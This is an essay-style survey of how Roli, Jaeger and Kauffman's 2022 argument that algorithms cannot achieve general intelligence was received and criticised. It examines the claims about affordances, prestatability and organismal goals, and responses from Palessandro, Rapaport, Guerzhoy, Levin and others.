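# Reception and criticism of Stuart Kauffman's claim that algorithmic AGI is impossible

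## The 2022 argument and who took it up

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with the full range of general intelligence, including the ability to choose its own goals and to cope with ill-defined situations. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s over whether a computer could have such intelligence. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argued that AGI is impossible for anything that runs on algorithms, because organisms keep finding new uses for the things around them and no algorithm can do that.

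Stuart Kauffman, the best known of the three, is a theoretical biologist who has written for half a century about how living systems organise themselves. Andrea Roli is a computer scientist at the University of Bologna. Johannes Jaeger, a biologist who has moved into philosophy, was at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna when the paper came out. People tend to attribute the claim to Kauffman, but the paper credits all three equally.

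The 2022 argument uses a screwdriver and an engine block as its central evidence about computers, but both examples come from earlier work on evolution. In *Emergence of Organisms*, Roli and Kauffman (2020) used them to argue that if nobody can deduce one use of a thing from another, there can be no deductive theory of how the living world evolves.

### From a screwdriver to AGI

An affordance is something in the surroundings that offers an agent an opportunity or an obstacle, given that agent's goals and abilities. For a person, a step is an opportunity to climb and a locked door is an obstacle to getting in. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson. In the 2022 paper, an algorithm is any computational process that can run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. This definition is broad enough to include programs that never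 halt, and neural networks as well as hand-written rules.

With those terms in place the argument runs as follows.

1. General intelligence requires an agent to find and exploit new affordances, which in plain language means improvising with whatever is at hand.
2. Nobody can prestate the uses of an object, that is, list or define them in advance. A screwdriver tightens screws. It also opens a can of paint, wedges a door, scrapes putty off a window, or stabs someone.
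3. Nobody can deduce one use from another. Nothing about tightening screws entails that the same tool will get the lid off a paint can.
4. An algorithm works only within its ontology, the set of objects, properties and relations that the program can represent. It can combine these in an enormous number of ways, but it cannot add a property or relation that the ontology did not at least implicitly contain.
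5. So an algorithm cannot find new affordances, and no algorithm can have general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues draw their opening premise from the AI researcher Herbert Roitblat's list of the marks of general intelligence. They say formal methods already handle reasoning, problem-solving, learning and inference impressively. They argue that the remaining abilities are hard and depend on affordances. These are common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity and making new representations of what one knows.

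The authors call the screwdriver's uses "indefinite" rather than "infinite", since there may or may not be infinitely many. What counts as a use depends on who is holding the screwdriver, what that person wants and what else is lying around, and all of these change as the person acts. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a wax-soaked rag, stuff it in the hole and hold it there with duct tape. Each object contributes a property that its makers didn't have in mind, and the person arrives at the solution without much of a plan.

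The engine block shows why deduction fails. Manufacturers build it to drive a car, but it can also be a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack (with bottles in the cylinder bores) or a tool for cracking coconuts on one of its corners. Someone using it as a paperweight can ignore the sharp corners needed to crack a coconut. The uses also form what statisticians call a nominal scale, a set of labels with no ranking or distance between them, so a search for a new use cannot get progressively closer to one.

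Roli and colleagues concede that a planning program, which searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal, could discover that an engine block opens coconuts. It would need a list of the block's properties that included hard, sharp corners, a rule that breakable things break when they hit such corners, and the fact that coconuts are breakable. But they argue that the program could not come up with a missing property or rule for itself. They compare its world to a box of LEGO bricks, where the combinations may be endless but the bricks and the ways of joining them are fixed. If a child also has sticky tape and a cutter, there is no longer a definite list of parts.

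They argue that other forms of inference do not help. Induction from many black ravens to "all ravens are black" presupposes that someone has already picked out ravens and blackness as the things to track. Inferring a flat battery from a car that won't start presupposes a particular way of dividing the car into parts. A Bayesian program, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in, might keep improving at judging engine blocks as paperweights without ever finding that they can also crack coconuts.

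The argument depends mostly on the claim about ontologies, and within that claim on the word "implicitly". A rule about sharp corners and breakable things covers many cases that its programmer never thought of, and the paper gives no measure of how much an ontology may implicitly contain before a discovery stops counting as new. Roli and colleagues liken their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved, and to the work of the mathematical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no single formal model of an organism is the largest. Unlike Gödel, however, they offer no formal proof and rely on examples to argue that uses cannot be listed.

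Roli and colleagues extend the claim to mathematics, where one might expect rules to suffice. One of their examples is a number riddle. Treating the digits as quantities leads to a complicated formula, but a reader who looks at their shapes sees that the answer is the number of closed loops, two in an 8 and one in a 6. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, described his work as stumbling about in a dark room until he found the light switch, then moving on to the next dark room. Roli and colleagues treat each switch as an insight, neither a deduction nor an induction, and conclude that insight is not algorithmic. This claim is bigger than the one about screwdrivers and has less support. It rests on a mathematician's recollection of how discovery felt and the agreement of two earlier writers, William Byers and Roger Penrose.

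### Why nothing matters to an algorithm

The argument about uses rests on another about needs. An agent looks for new uses because it needs something, and Roli and colleagues hold that only organisms have needs.

A living cell makes, maintains and repairs itself, a capacity that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named autopoiesis. It does this through organizational closure, in which a system's parts produce and maintain the conditions for one another. Enzymes steer the cell's chemical reactions without being changed by them, and the cell's reactions replace the enzymes. This takes constant physical work, and the cell falls apart if the work stops. If such a system also regulates its own boundary, it can respond to its surroundings by selecting actions according to what is good or bad for it. On this account, it then has the goals of staying alive, reproducing and flourishing.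 It needs neither consciousness nor a nervous system to have these goals, so bacteria have them too.

The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, uses "agent" for anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Roli and colleagues think that using the same word for algorithms and organisms hides a large difference. They argue that when an algorithm connects perception to action, the inputs entirely determine the outputs, even if in intricate and probabilistic ways, and no action originates in the system's own organization. Any goals come from the designers. They conclude that "nothing matters to an algorithm." An affordance exists only relative to somebody's goals, so a system without goals of its own can find only the affordances that its programmers wrote in or that follow logically from what they wrote.

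This gives the paper a second, separate argument for the same conclusion. Someone could believe that a learning system extends its own ontology and still deny that it wants anything, or accept that a machine has goals of a sort and doubt that it ever gets beyond its starting categories. Either argument, if sound, would show that machines cannot find new affordances, so a critic has to rebut both.

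### What the claim covers

Roli and colleagues allow that researchers may build powerful AI systems with "quite impressive and general abilities", but they deny that any system equivalent to a universal Turing machine can achieve full AGI. They also accept that programmers can always extend a formal model to include a behaviour it had missed. They argue that this process never ends, so no model ever covers everything an organism might do.

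The paper argues that robots are also limited to categories fixed beforehand, even though they have bodies and interact with the physical world. It accepts that a four-legged robot can learn a better gait from the forces it senses in its legs. Its counterexample is a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. Moving at random, the robot bumps into the block and registers "hard and sharp", but it cannot tell that this matters to the task while "move to the left" does not. If success takes several such discoveries in a row, none deducible from the others, the robot cannot tell whether it is making progress, because it has no score to improve until the coconut cracks. It could succeed only by luck, after an unknown length of time. If engineers program in the needed inferences beforehand, the paper no longer counts the result as a new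 affordance.

They anticipate the reply that deep learning finds patterns nobody specified. They answer that a neural network still has an ontology, implicit in the algorithm and the training set-up. People choose the variables between which the network can find correlations and the function it maximises or minimises. They also do not think surprising behaviour counts against their argument. A chess program may surprise a grandmaster, but its moves still follow from the rules and the search.

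The impossibility claim applies only to "the current algorithmic frame of AI research", and Roli and colleagues suggest robots or computing devices made of living cells as an alternative. They are curious about that prospect but also somewhat apprehensive, because a machine that really chose its own goals would by definition not share human ones and might be beyond human control.

Roli and colleagues take seriously the objection that observers may be unable to tell a sophisticated mimic from a true agent. They admit that, if so, their argument may have no practical importance. They reply that their account explains self-maintenance and self-repair as well as behaviour, and that it makes better sense of agency than an account based on inputs and outputs. They add that nobody has yet tested these basic abilities in a laboratory, though they expect someone to. This reply defends their biology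 but does not name a task that an organism could do and a program could not.

If the argument holds, two further conclusions follow. The first is that computer simulations of evolution can never be truly open-ended. In Avida, a program in which digital "organisms" copy themselves, mutate and compete, some organisms learn to exploit new food sources, but only because the programmers made those sources edible from the start. The second is that fears of AGI as a threat to human survival are "greatly exaggerated", because no machine will want to replace anybody. Roli and colleagues end with a quip that Facebook, rather than Skynet, "will probably kill us in the end", and they still call rules for AI urgent.

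### Reception

The evolutionary half of the paper helps explain why it appeared in *Frontiers in Ecology and Evolution*. The journal received the manuscript at the end of October 2021 and published it on 28 January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT. The paper mentions only one large language model, GPT-3. Such models are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to continue or answer it.

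The journal names the paper's two reviewers. They were Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who writes on the origins of language and mind, and Kalevi Kull of the University of Tartu, a leading figure in biosemiotics, the study of signs and meaning in living things. The authors say that biosemiotics reaches insights very similar to theirs, and they cite an article that Kull co-wrote. Both reviewers were well placed to judge what the paper says about organisms, but neither was a computer scientist, and the headline claim depends on what the paper says about computation.

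Freethink, an online magazine, and Gigazine, a Japanese news site, covered the paper for general readers. The people who argue most about AGI seem to have paid it little attention. A user of LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, reported in *Thoughts on paper "How Organisms Come to Know the World"* that a search of that site and the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion board, had found no post or comment about the paper. This is a little surprising, because the paper cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Toby Ord, whom members of both forums read closely, as examples of people whose fears it describes as overblown. The user had read only the abstract, said they had almost no technical knowledge, and wanted to know how the claim could be reconciled with systems that learn. Some replies were dismissive.

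Academic readers took more notice. On 24 May 2026, the University of Bologna's repository entry for Roli and colleagues showed 59 citations in Scopus and 47 in Web of Science. The Scopus figure averages about fourteen a year, which is respectable for a theoretical paper but small for a claimed proof that a heavily funded industry cannot reach its goal. The entry does not break the totals down by field or separate endorsements from disputes and passing mentions.

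Jaeger, a co-author of the 2022 paper, continued this work with a point-by-point comparison of living and algorithmic systems (2023). In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Vervaeke, Riedl and colleagues argued that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms pick out what matters in a situation.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) cite that 2024 article in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, a long survey in artificial life research of whether minds can do more than Turing machines. They are not replying to the 2022 paper, but they are sympathetic to its general direction, suggesting that cognitive science has mistaken a limit on computation for a limit on cognition and should examine non-algorithmic possibilities rigorously. They are more careful, though, about what has been established. Mathematicians have proved that some problems are undecidable, meaning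 that no algorithm can answer every case, but every such result in physics relies on some kind of infinity, and nobody has shown that undecidability exists in nature.

Biologically minded writers have also attributed cognition to machines. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles draws on much of the same material as Roli and colleagues: the idea that each organism lives in its own perceived world, Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs, biosemiotics, and Deacon's books. In *Modes of Cognition*, she judges whether something is cognitive by asking whether it senses, interprets, responds flexibly, anticipates and learns. After questioning ChatGPT about a Henry James story famous for its ambiguity, she concludes that large language models have cognitive capabilities. Hayles wrote independently of the 2022 paper, and her bibliography lists neither it nor any of its authors. Still, her essay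 is evidence that someone can take meaning in bacteria and plants seriously without concluding that machines are incapable of it.

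## Does the conclusion follow from the premises?

The 2022 argument depends on the inference that no algorithm can find a new use for a screwdriver because nobody can list all its uses in advance. This inference has a gap, since a program does not need a list of answers to produce them.

There are infinitely many prime numbers, so no complete list of them exists, but a short program can still find them. It checks each whole number from 2 upwards and prints it if no smaller number above 1 divides it exactly. For example, it skips 91, which is 7 times 13, and prints 97, which has no such divisor. The program stores no primes beforehand, yet it will reach any given prime if it runs for long enough.

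The program has a queue of candidates (the whole numbers) and a test in place of a list. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands give the textbook definition, under which a set is computable if some step-by-step procedure correctly decides, for any candidate, whether it belongs to the set.

Unlike primes, the uses of a screwdriver may have no order in which a program could try them all and no test for whether it has found one. Nobody has proposed such an order, and what counts as a use depends on who is holding the tool and what that person wants, whereas 97 is prime for everyone. Roli and colleagues could also reply that every prime was implicit in the definition of a prime, so printing 97 discovers nothing in their sense. The prime example therefore shows that "cannot be listed" is too weak a premise, but not that programs can find new uses. Roli and colleagues also need the premise that there is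 no workable test or no way of generating candidates.

Once a goal is fixed, it is often easy to test whether something achieves it. Someone who wants a coconut open can see whether it is open without having a list of the things that open coconuts. There is no such test when the goal itself is unsettled, but a version of the argument based on unsettled goals depends on the separate claim that machines have no goals of their own.

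A program can also find things when no general test exists. Palessandro (2026) gives a mathematical example in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, an independent study of Kauffman's idea that some possibilities cannot be prestated. Its bibliography does not list the 2022 paper. The example has an endless row of hidden binary digits and one visible digit. At each step the system may copy a hidden digit into the visible place, and a hidden digit becomes "relevant" when someone needs it to predict the visible one. In one version the system copies the digits in order, so it is known in advance that each will eventually matter. In another, the system runs every program a little at a time, giving program number *n* its own number as input, and copies hidden digit *n* only when program *n* halts.

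Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt. So no algorithm can determine in advance which digits will become relevant. Anyone who runs the system will still see each relevant digit turn up in a finite time, but there is no general way to be sure that a given digit will never matter.

Palessandro's example shows that even if no algorithm can predict what will matter, it doesn't follow that no algorithm can find what matters. The example doesn't settle the screwdriver case, because Palessandro supplies the complete row of digits at the start, and Kauffman claims that nobody has such a row for evolution.

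### LEGO, pixels and senses

Roli and colleagues respond that an algorithm only recombines elements it already had, like a child with nothing but LEGO bricks. Once the child also has tape and a cutter, they argue, what counts as a meaningful way of joining two pieces depends on the circumstances and the child's whims, and a purely algorithmic treatment is no longer possible.

But the tape and the cutter only defeat a program that represents bricks as indivisible units. Engineers' design software represents solid shapes and their positions. In such a program, a brick sliced diagonally and stuck to another at forty degrees is one more arrangement, though no programmer ever thought of it. The illustration therefore shows only that a vocabulary can be too coarse, not that every vocabulary is. The authors can fairly object that the design software can't determine which arrangements are worth making,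 but that objection concerns relevance, whereas the LEGO story was supposed to be about what a program can represent.

The same question of level arises for systems that learn. An image program receives pixels, and a language model receives tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Engineers fix both in advance, but this does not settle whether they also fix the system's concepts.

Palessandro treats a higher-level description as a grouping of detailed states that ignores the differences within each group, and there are vastly more possible groupings than states. Palessandro does not discuss images, but the same arithmetic applies to them. A three-by-three grid of black or white pixels can show 512 pictures. The number of ways to sort those pictures into "has the feature" and "lacks the feature" is 2 to the power of 512, a number with 155 digits. One such sorting is "contains a closed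 loop", the idea that solved the number riddle in the 2022 paper, and it depends on the whole picture because no single pixel contains a loop.

So fixed inputs do not imply fixed concepts. But counting the possible concepts doesn't show that a program will find a useful one, and nearly all of these sortings are meaningless. Palessandro similarly warns that most groupings of physical states have no apparent physical meaning. Experiments are needed to determine whether learning systems find the useful concepts.

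Roli and colleagues do not ask whether their argument also applies to organisms, and it seems that it might. A person's eyes and ears respond to a limited range of signals, and a person can't grow a new sense organ while fixing a leaking ceiling. If a fixed set of inputs limits a program to its starting categories, it should limit a person in the same way. They do say that evolution expands what organisms can distinguish, because heritable variation can preserve a useful action for later generations. But that process helps a lineage over many generations and doesn't explain how one individual with a cork and a rag gets beyond the categories he or she started with. To explain that, they have to say that organisms regroup what they sense in a way that algorithms can't, which is the conclusion they were arguing for.

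Kauffman could reject the mathematics altogether. *The world is not a theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) argues that set theory does not apply to affordances, so there can be no mathematical theory of them. On that view, counting groupings of pixels is irrelevant. But "computable" is itself a mathematical term that applies to functions, which take members of one set to members of another. The 2022 paper concludes that some behaviours of organisms are not Turing-computable. Showing this in the ordinary sense would mean specifying a function that no Turing machine computes, as Turing did with the halting problem. If affordances do not form sets, there is no such function to specify, and the question of whether an algorithm could compute it has no answer, rather than a negative one.

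### Memory and history

In their 2022 paper, Roli and colleagues write that the inputs of an algorithmic system entirely determine its outputs, and that "there are no actions that emanate from the historicity of internal organization." A LessWrong commenter thought the argument failed at this second claim. Large language models have gigabytes of weights, the numerical settings learned in training, and can also take in up to millions of tokens of recent text. The commenter considered both to be internal history, and suspected that "historicity of internal organization" was an obscure way of saying "memory".

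The paper's argument involves more than memory. It describes each organized state of a living thing as growing out of earlier ones, so a cell's history is one of rebuilding itself. A model's weights record what happened in training, but they do not repair the chips that store them. If this is the intended meaning, a bigger memory would not give a model that kind of history, and the commenter hasn't refuted the paper's biology.

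The commenter is still right about the sentence as it stands. Two models with different training may answer the same question differently, so the question alone does not determine the answer. The claim can be saved by counting everything the model ever received as input, but then it's fair to count an organism's genes and its whole past as input too, and it is no longer obvious that the organism originates much. The paper describes an organism's choices as depending at least partly on its internal organization, and a trained model's outputs also fit that description. The model lacks self-production, but the argument needs a further reason why finding a new use for a screwdriver should require it.

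*Indeterminism in Large Language Models* also challenges the idea of fixed outputs, although it cites the 2022 paper with approval as one of several works that criticise rule-based models for neglecting the embodied and context-sensitive side of cognition. It argues that tiny numerical errors in the hardware grow as they pass through a deep network, so a model's behaviour is not fully repeatable. It then proposes this as a possible basis for new behaviour and artificial agency. This does little to weaken the 2022 argument, because Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman already allowed for outputs that depend probabilistically on inputs, and an unrepeatable event, such as a coin toss, need not be anyone's action.

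### Surprise

Roli and colleagues argue that programs produce nothing new, even when they surprise the people who write them. They attribute the surprise to the observer's lack of information or computing power, as in their example of a chess program. They accept that the only way to learn what some programs will do is to run them in full, but they hold that the output is still deducible, even if nobody could have deduced it in time.

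This is an adequate answer to the mere fact of surprise, but it relies on a weak sense of "deducible". Every step in a weather forecasting program follows exactly from the one before, yet the forecast can still be wrong, because tomorrow's rain does not follow logically from today's measurements. The claim that all algorithms operate deductively is true of their steps, but it doesn't follow that a program can only reach conclusions already contained in its information about the world.

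If the claim is about the program's steps, it can't be tested. Whatever a program did with an engine block, a defender of the claim could trace it back to the code and inputs and refuse to call it new. That protects the argument from counterexamples, but it then shows only how the word "new" is used in the paper, not what machines will be able to do.

Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026) restate their reply for language models in *Artificial intelligence*. They maintain that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but are not "unprestatable". Real novelty, they say, arises where nobody can predict how the space of possibilities itself will change, as in the evolution of the biosphere and in some human art. This states the distinction more clearly than in 2022, but Palessandro's results make it harder to use the distinction to separate computers from organisms. In the model with the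 hidden digits, the process is entirely computable, yet no algorithm can decide the relevant variables of its future. Palessandro also proves that everything in a finite, deterministic and fully specified system is prestatable in principle, if only by a hopelessly long search. Real computers are finite. If organisms and their surroundings also have finitely many distinguishable states and follow fixed rules, the same theorem covers them. If they do not, a robot moving through those surroundings faces the same unlisted possibilities as an animal.

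### Gödel and Rosen

The 2022 paper comes closest to a mathematical argument in its comparison with Gödel and Rosen. Rosen used category theory, the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them, to draw an abstract diagram of the processes in a living system. Roli and colleagues credit him with a proof that such a system has no largest model. People have often taken Rosen to have shown that no computer can simulate an organism, which Roli and colleagues call a misreading. Other researchers have modelled Rosen's diagram in a functional programming style. Roli and colleagues conclude from Rosen's work only that every formal model will miss some behaviours, however often anyone extends it.

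Even if every model misses something, different models may miss different things, so there may be nothing that all of them miss. Gödel's theorem is similar in that a stronger system can prove the statement a weaker one could not, but then has another statement it cannot prove. Applied to organisms, this argument would show that no algorithm covers everything an organism might ever do. AGI requires less than that, since we consider people generally intelligent even though no single person covers everything a person might do.

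The comparison even suggests that the shortfall could be small. The authors note that mathematicians kept using number theory after Gödel, and that relevant statements falling outside the theory are extremely rare in practice. If the behaviours that a good formal model leaves out are just as rare, a machine might lack all of them and still be generally intelligent.

Gödel's proof also gives a method for constructing, for a given formal system, a statement that the system cannot prove. The 2022 paper has no comparable method for taking an algorithm and identifying a use for an object that the algorithm cannot find. Cracking a coconut with an engine block is not an example, since the paper accepts that a planning program with the right facts could find that use.

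### Two other impossibility claims

Two other groups have argued that AGI is out of reach, and both have drawn detailed criticism. Neither their arguments nor the criticisms were written in response to the 2022 paper, but some of the criticisms also apply to it.

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible. Their premises are that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them operate inside a computer.

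In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a response to the book, Rapaport (2024) objects that this shows at most a practical impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith repeatedly say that no known or existing type of mathematics will do, but an argument for impossibility needs the extra premise that no other type could exist. They write, for example, that there are three types of Turing-computable mathematical logic, and Rapaport names three more. He also asks why anyone would need a perfect model of a brain. Human drivers are imperfect, and a self-driving car only has to have fewer serious accidents than they do. An AGI would have to perform within the range of human ability, but it could use any method and would not have to copy a brain.

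In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith restated their case in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that nobody can obtain a model of the brain's dynamics, and say they never claimed that those dynamics would be uncomputable once known. Simulating a brain from physics would require specifying the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with surroundings that constantly exchange energy with them. They also argue that a machine can't learn the model from data, because human behaviour is non-ergodic, meaning that what happens along one history can differ from the average over many. They borrow an example from economics, a bet that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across players grows by 5% a round, but one win and one loss together leave a player with 90% of the original stake, so almost everyone who keeps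 playing goes broke. A program trained on past data is guaranteed to perform well only if the future resembles the past in the right statistical way, and they hold that in human life it never does.

They make a good point against a popular reply, which cites the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. The theorem shows that suitable settings exist, but not that training will find them. The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that training will fail, though, and the restatement leaves unanswered Rapaport's question about why a machine would need a complete model of a brain. People also cope with an unpredictable world without such a model.

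van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, start from the opposite end to Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman. They grant that cognition is a form of computation and claim to prove that building it by machine learning is intractable. Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and use any learning method, present or future. The task is to find a program of limited length that does appreciably better than chance at producing behaviour a human might produce. They argue that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which computer scientists know no fast general method. To get there they show that a machine which solved Dr. Ingenia's problem could also solve another hard one, telling a data source that some short program predicts perfectly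 from one where every short program does barely better than a coin toss.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof is flawed because it lets the examples come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, whereas human behaviour is one particular source with a great deal of structure. The proof would work just as well if "human behaviour" were replaced with "labels for photographs", so it would also rule out the image recognition that neural networks have been doing since 2012, and even learning to tell a bright image from a dark one. Guerzhoy thinks that anyone repairing the proof would have to define "human-like" mathematically and account for the built-in biases that suit learning methods to some kinds of data. He does not claim that machine learning will produce AGI.

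Guerzhoy's substitution test also works on the 2022 argument. Nobody can list every possible photograph of a cat in advance, yet programs recognise cats in photographs they have never encountered. If algorithms could not handle things that can't be listed in advance, these programs would not work. Roli and colleagues would answer that somebody chose the category "cat" beforehand, which is true, but then the argument again depends on the choice of categories rather than on listing. The demand for definitions applies here too. "Human-like" was a problem for van Rooij and colleagues, and "implicitly" is a similar problem in the 2022 paper, because the whole argument depends on how much a program's starting categories implicitly contain.

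Rapaport's complaint about perfection applies fully, because a machine could have general intelligence without reproducing every possible behaviour of an organism. His complaint about unknown mathematics applies less well, because the 2022 paper defines an algorithm so broadly that even a new kind of model would be ruled out if it ran on a computer. That breadth is an advantage over Landgrebe and Smith, but it also raises the standard of proof, because the argument must cover every possible algorithm. The paper instead supports its claim with examples about screwdrivers, engine blocks and LEGO. Guerzhoy could point to the line where van Rooij and colleagues' proof went wrong, but the 2022 paper contains no proof, so a critic can only ask for the missing premise.

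## Are organisms and machines different in kind?

The second argument in the 2022 paper, which does not involve lists, is that only something that keeps itself alive can have goals, and only something with goals can find a use for an object. On this view, a program cannot find a use for anything, however it searches. Biologists and philosophers have debated the first claim at length, but mostly in discussions about cells rather than in reply to Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman.

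### From self-maintenance to goals

The account begins with what Kauffman calls the work-constraint cycle. Energy does useful work only if something channels it. In a car engine, the cylinder walls stop the hot gas from spreading in every direction, so it pushes the piston. The walls are a constraint, and none of the engine's work goes into making new walls. In a cell, part of the work rebuilds the constraints, such as the membrane and enzymes. *Life as Plasmas* (2026), a general paper on autonomy in physical systems, uses this to distinguish a cell from a flame. Both need a constant supply of energy, but only the cell actively maintains the conditions it needs to persist.

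Roli and colleagues say a cell has goals once it also regulates its own boundary. They write that "the transition from matter to mattering takes place" at this point.

This is plausible for bacteria and sugar, but less so for goals that have little to do with survival. Andrew Wiles didn't need to prove Fermat's last theorem to survive, and people sometimes starve themselves for a cause. Organizational closure might explain why creatures want anything at all, but not why a goal must start there to guide a search. A plumber who stops a customer's leak gets the goal from the customer and can still improvise with a cork and a rag. Roli and colleagues could answer that the plumber has underlying wants of his own, such as getting paid. That's true, but wanting to be paid doesn't explain how he comes to use the cork.

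*Naturalizing relevance realization*, which Jaeger wrote with Anna Riedl, Alex Djedovic, John Vervaeke and Denis Walsh, tries to connect having something at stake with knowing what to do. It builds on the 2022 paper and borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world every problem is well defined, as in a chess puzzle, where the pieces and legal moves are given. In a large world useful signals are scarce and ambiguous, and most of what is going on doesn't matter. Before an organism can reason about a large world, it has to turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one by picking out what is relevant. Jaeger and his co-authors call this relevance realization and attribute it to every living thing, including bacteria.

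They compare relevance to evolutionary fitness. No feature of the world is relevant in every situation, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment. Organisms cope by setting opposed strategies against each other, checking their progress and switching if necessary. For example, a foraging animal might stay with a bush it knows or look for a better one. They call this opponent processing and describe it as a Darwinian process in which strategies compete instead of individuals.

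It's a useful description, but an odd basis for saying that the process isn't algorithmic. Programmers have been simulating natural selection for decades, and weighing a known reward against the chance of a better one is a textbook problem in machine learning. Jaeger and his co-authors therefore need a further argument, which is that goals, actions and affordances continually remake one another, and that true motivation comes only from being fragile and mortal. They accept that designers can impose a motivation that mimics aspects of the real one. Fragility alone doesn't settle whether a system with such a motivation would pick out the wrong things, which is what matters for AGI.

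They also write that algorithms can't solve the problem of relevance because "they never even encounter it". That may be true of a chess program, but a delivery robot has to cross the same streets as people, and it gets stuck if it attends to the wrong things.

### The Cyborg Myth

Jaeger applies this biology to brains in *The Cyborg Myth*, which began as a talk in Vienna in February 2026. Its target is a thought experiment from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, in which neurons are replaced one by one with electronic devices that do exactly the same job, until the whole brain is electronic. The argument is that if the mind doesn't vanish at any point, it must depend on what the parts do and not on what they are made of.

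Jaeger compares this with the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one. A plank has one job, and a shipwright can make another that does it equally well. A neuron grows, maintains itself, responds to chemical signals and to cells that aren't neurons, and behaves differently depending on its past. He argues that nobody can write a finite list of everything a neuron might do, so nobody can know that a device does all of it. A ship can also be repaired in dry dock, but a brain has to keep running during the repairs because "any interruption would be lethal".

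The point about neurons is a good objection to the assumption that copying their electrical signals would be enough. It is a weaker objection to AGI, which needn't replace anyone's neurons. The point about interruption is too strong as stated, because fertility clinics freeze human embryos in liquid nitrogen, which nearly stops their metabolism, and thaw them years later.

Jaeger explains why the list of functions can't be completed by using a diagram of the cell by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, who built on Rosen's work. Enzymes link amino acids into chains, which fold into working proteins, including the enzymes themselves. Other proteins sit in the membrane and pump chemicals in and out, which keeps the cell's interior in the narrow range of conditions that the chains need to fold. So folding and the conditions inside the cell depend on each other. Mathematicians call a definition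 impredicative if it refers to a collection that includes the thing it defines. Jaeger's harmless example is "the biggest fish in the pond". He concludes that nobody can precisely define the cell's state space, the full set of conditions the cell could be in, and that no simulation can capture everything the cell might do.

But a program can find the biggest fish in the pond by measuring them all and keeping the largest. Mutual dependence isn't necessarily a problem for computers either. Engineers often solve for two quantities that depend on each other by guessing one, working out the other, and repeating until the numbers stop changing. Jaeger has to show that computers can't handle the cell's kind of circular dependence, and the arrows in the diagram don't show that.

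He also states his conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. On the Brain Inspired podcast in July 2026 (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*), he called his case "an incompleteness argument about modeling", meaning that every model of a living thing leaves something out. In *The Cyborg Myth*, he maintains that organisms can do things no machine ever will, and that whether current computer architectures could support a self is not even an open empirical question. The weaker claim doesn't imply the stronger one. Every model of the weather also leaves something out, but we can't infer from this whether the weather has goals.

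### Levin's continuum

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, agrees that cells have goals but rejects the sharp line between organisms and machines. *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, an essay by Levin, lists Kauffman and Roli's work on the evolution of the biosphere among the thoughtful writing for the opposing view, but it isn't a reply to the 2022 paper and doesn't discuss its argument about AGI.

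Levin complains that people who say living things aren't machines rarely specify whether they mean twentieth-century machines, today's machines, or anything engineers might ever build. He largely accepts the claim for existing machines but expects it to have "a very short shelf-life". He also asks how a strict division would classify a being that is half human cells and half engineered circuitry. He sees no reason why only mutation and selection should be able to make minds, since engineers can use the same trial and error and add design to it.

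Levin argues instead that to call a system a machine or an agent is to propose a way of dealing with it, not to say what it really is. One might rewire a clock, reset a thermostat, train a dog or reason with a person, and experiments show which approach works for a given system. Treating a body as a mechanism works for an orthopaedic surgeon but not for a psychotherapist. On this view, following an algorithm doesn't rule out having a mind, just as obeying the laws of chemistry doesn't rule it out for a brain. Levin leaves open whether any particular program has a mind.

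Jaeger defines a machine as any physical system whose functions a universal Turing machine can simulate perfectly. A real laptop is an awkward case for this definition, because it gathers dust, overheats and occasionally flips a bit when a cosmic ray hits it. Jaeger can reply that none of this is part of the laptop's function, but then whether the laptop is a machine depends partly on what we decide to ignore, which is close to what Levin says.

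Levin's approach has its own problem. Roli and colleagues retell a story from Douglas Hofstadter about a dot of red light in San Francisco's Exploratorium that moves along the walls and slips away whenever a visitor tries to touch it. Visitors can predict the dot quite well by supposing that it wants to escape, though it runs on simple feedback. If a system has a goal whenever assuming one helps us predict it, then the dot has a goal. Levin could accept this and put the dot near the thermostat at the low end of his continuum, but that wouldn't answer Roli and colleagues' question of whether anything matters to the dot.

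In *Ingressing Minds*, Levin (2026) proposes that both living and engineered bodies take on patterns from a non-physical space, which contains mathematical truths and some patterns that are kinds of minds. He calls traditional computationalist views insufficient and the usual distinctions between organisms and machines artificial. He therefore rejects both the idea that a mind is just a program and the idea that only organisms can have one.

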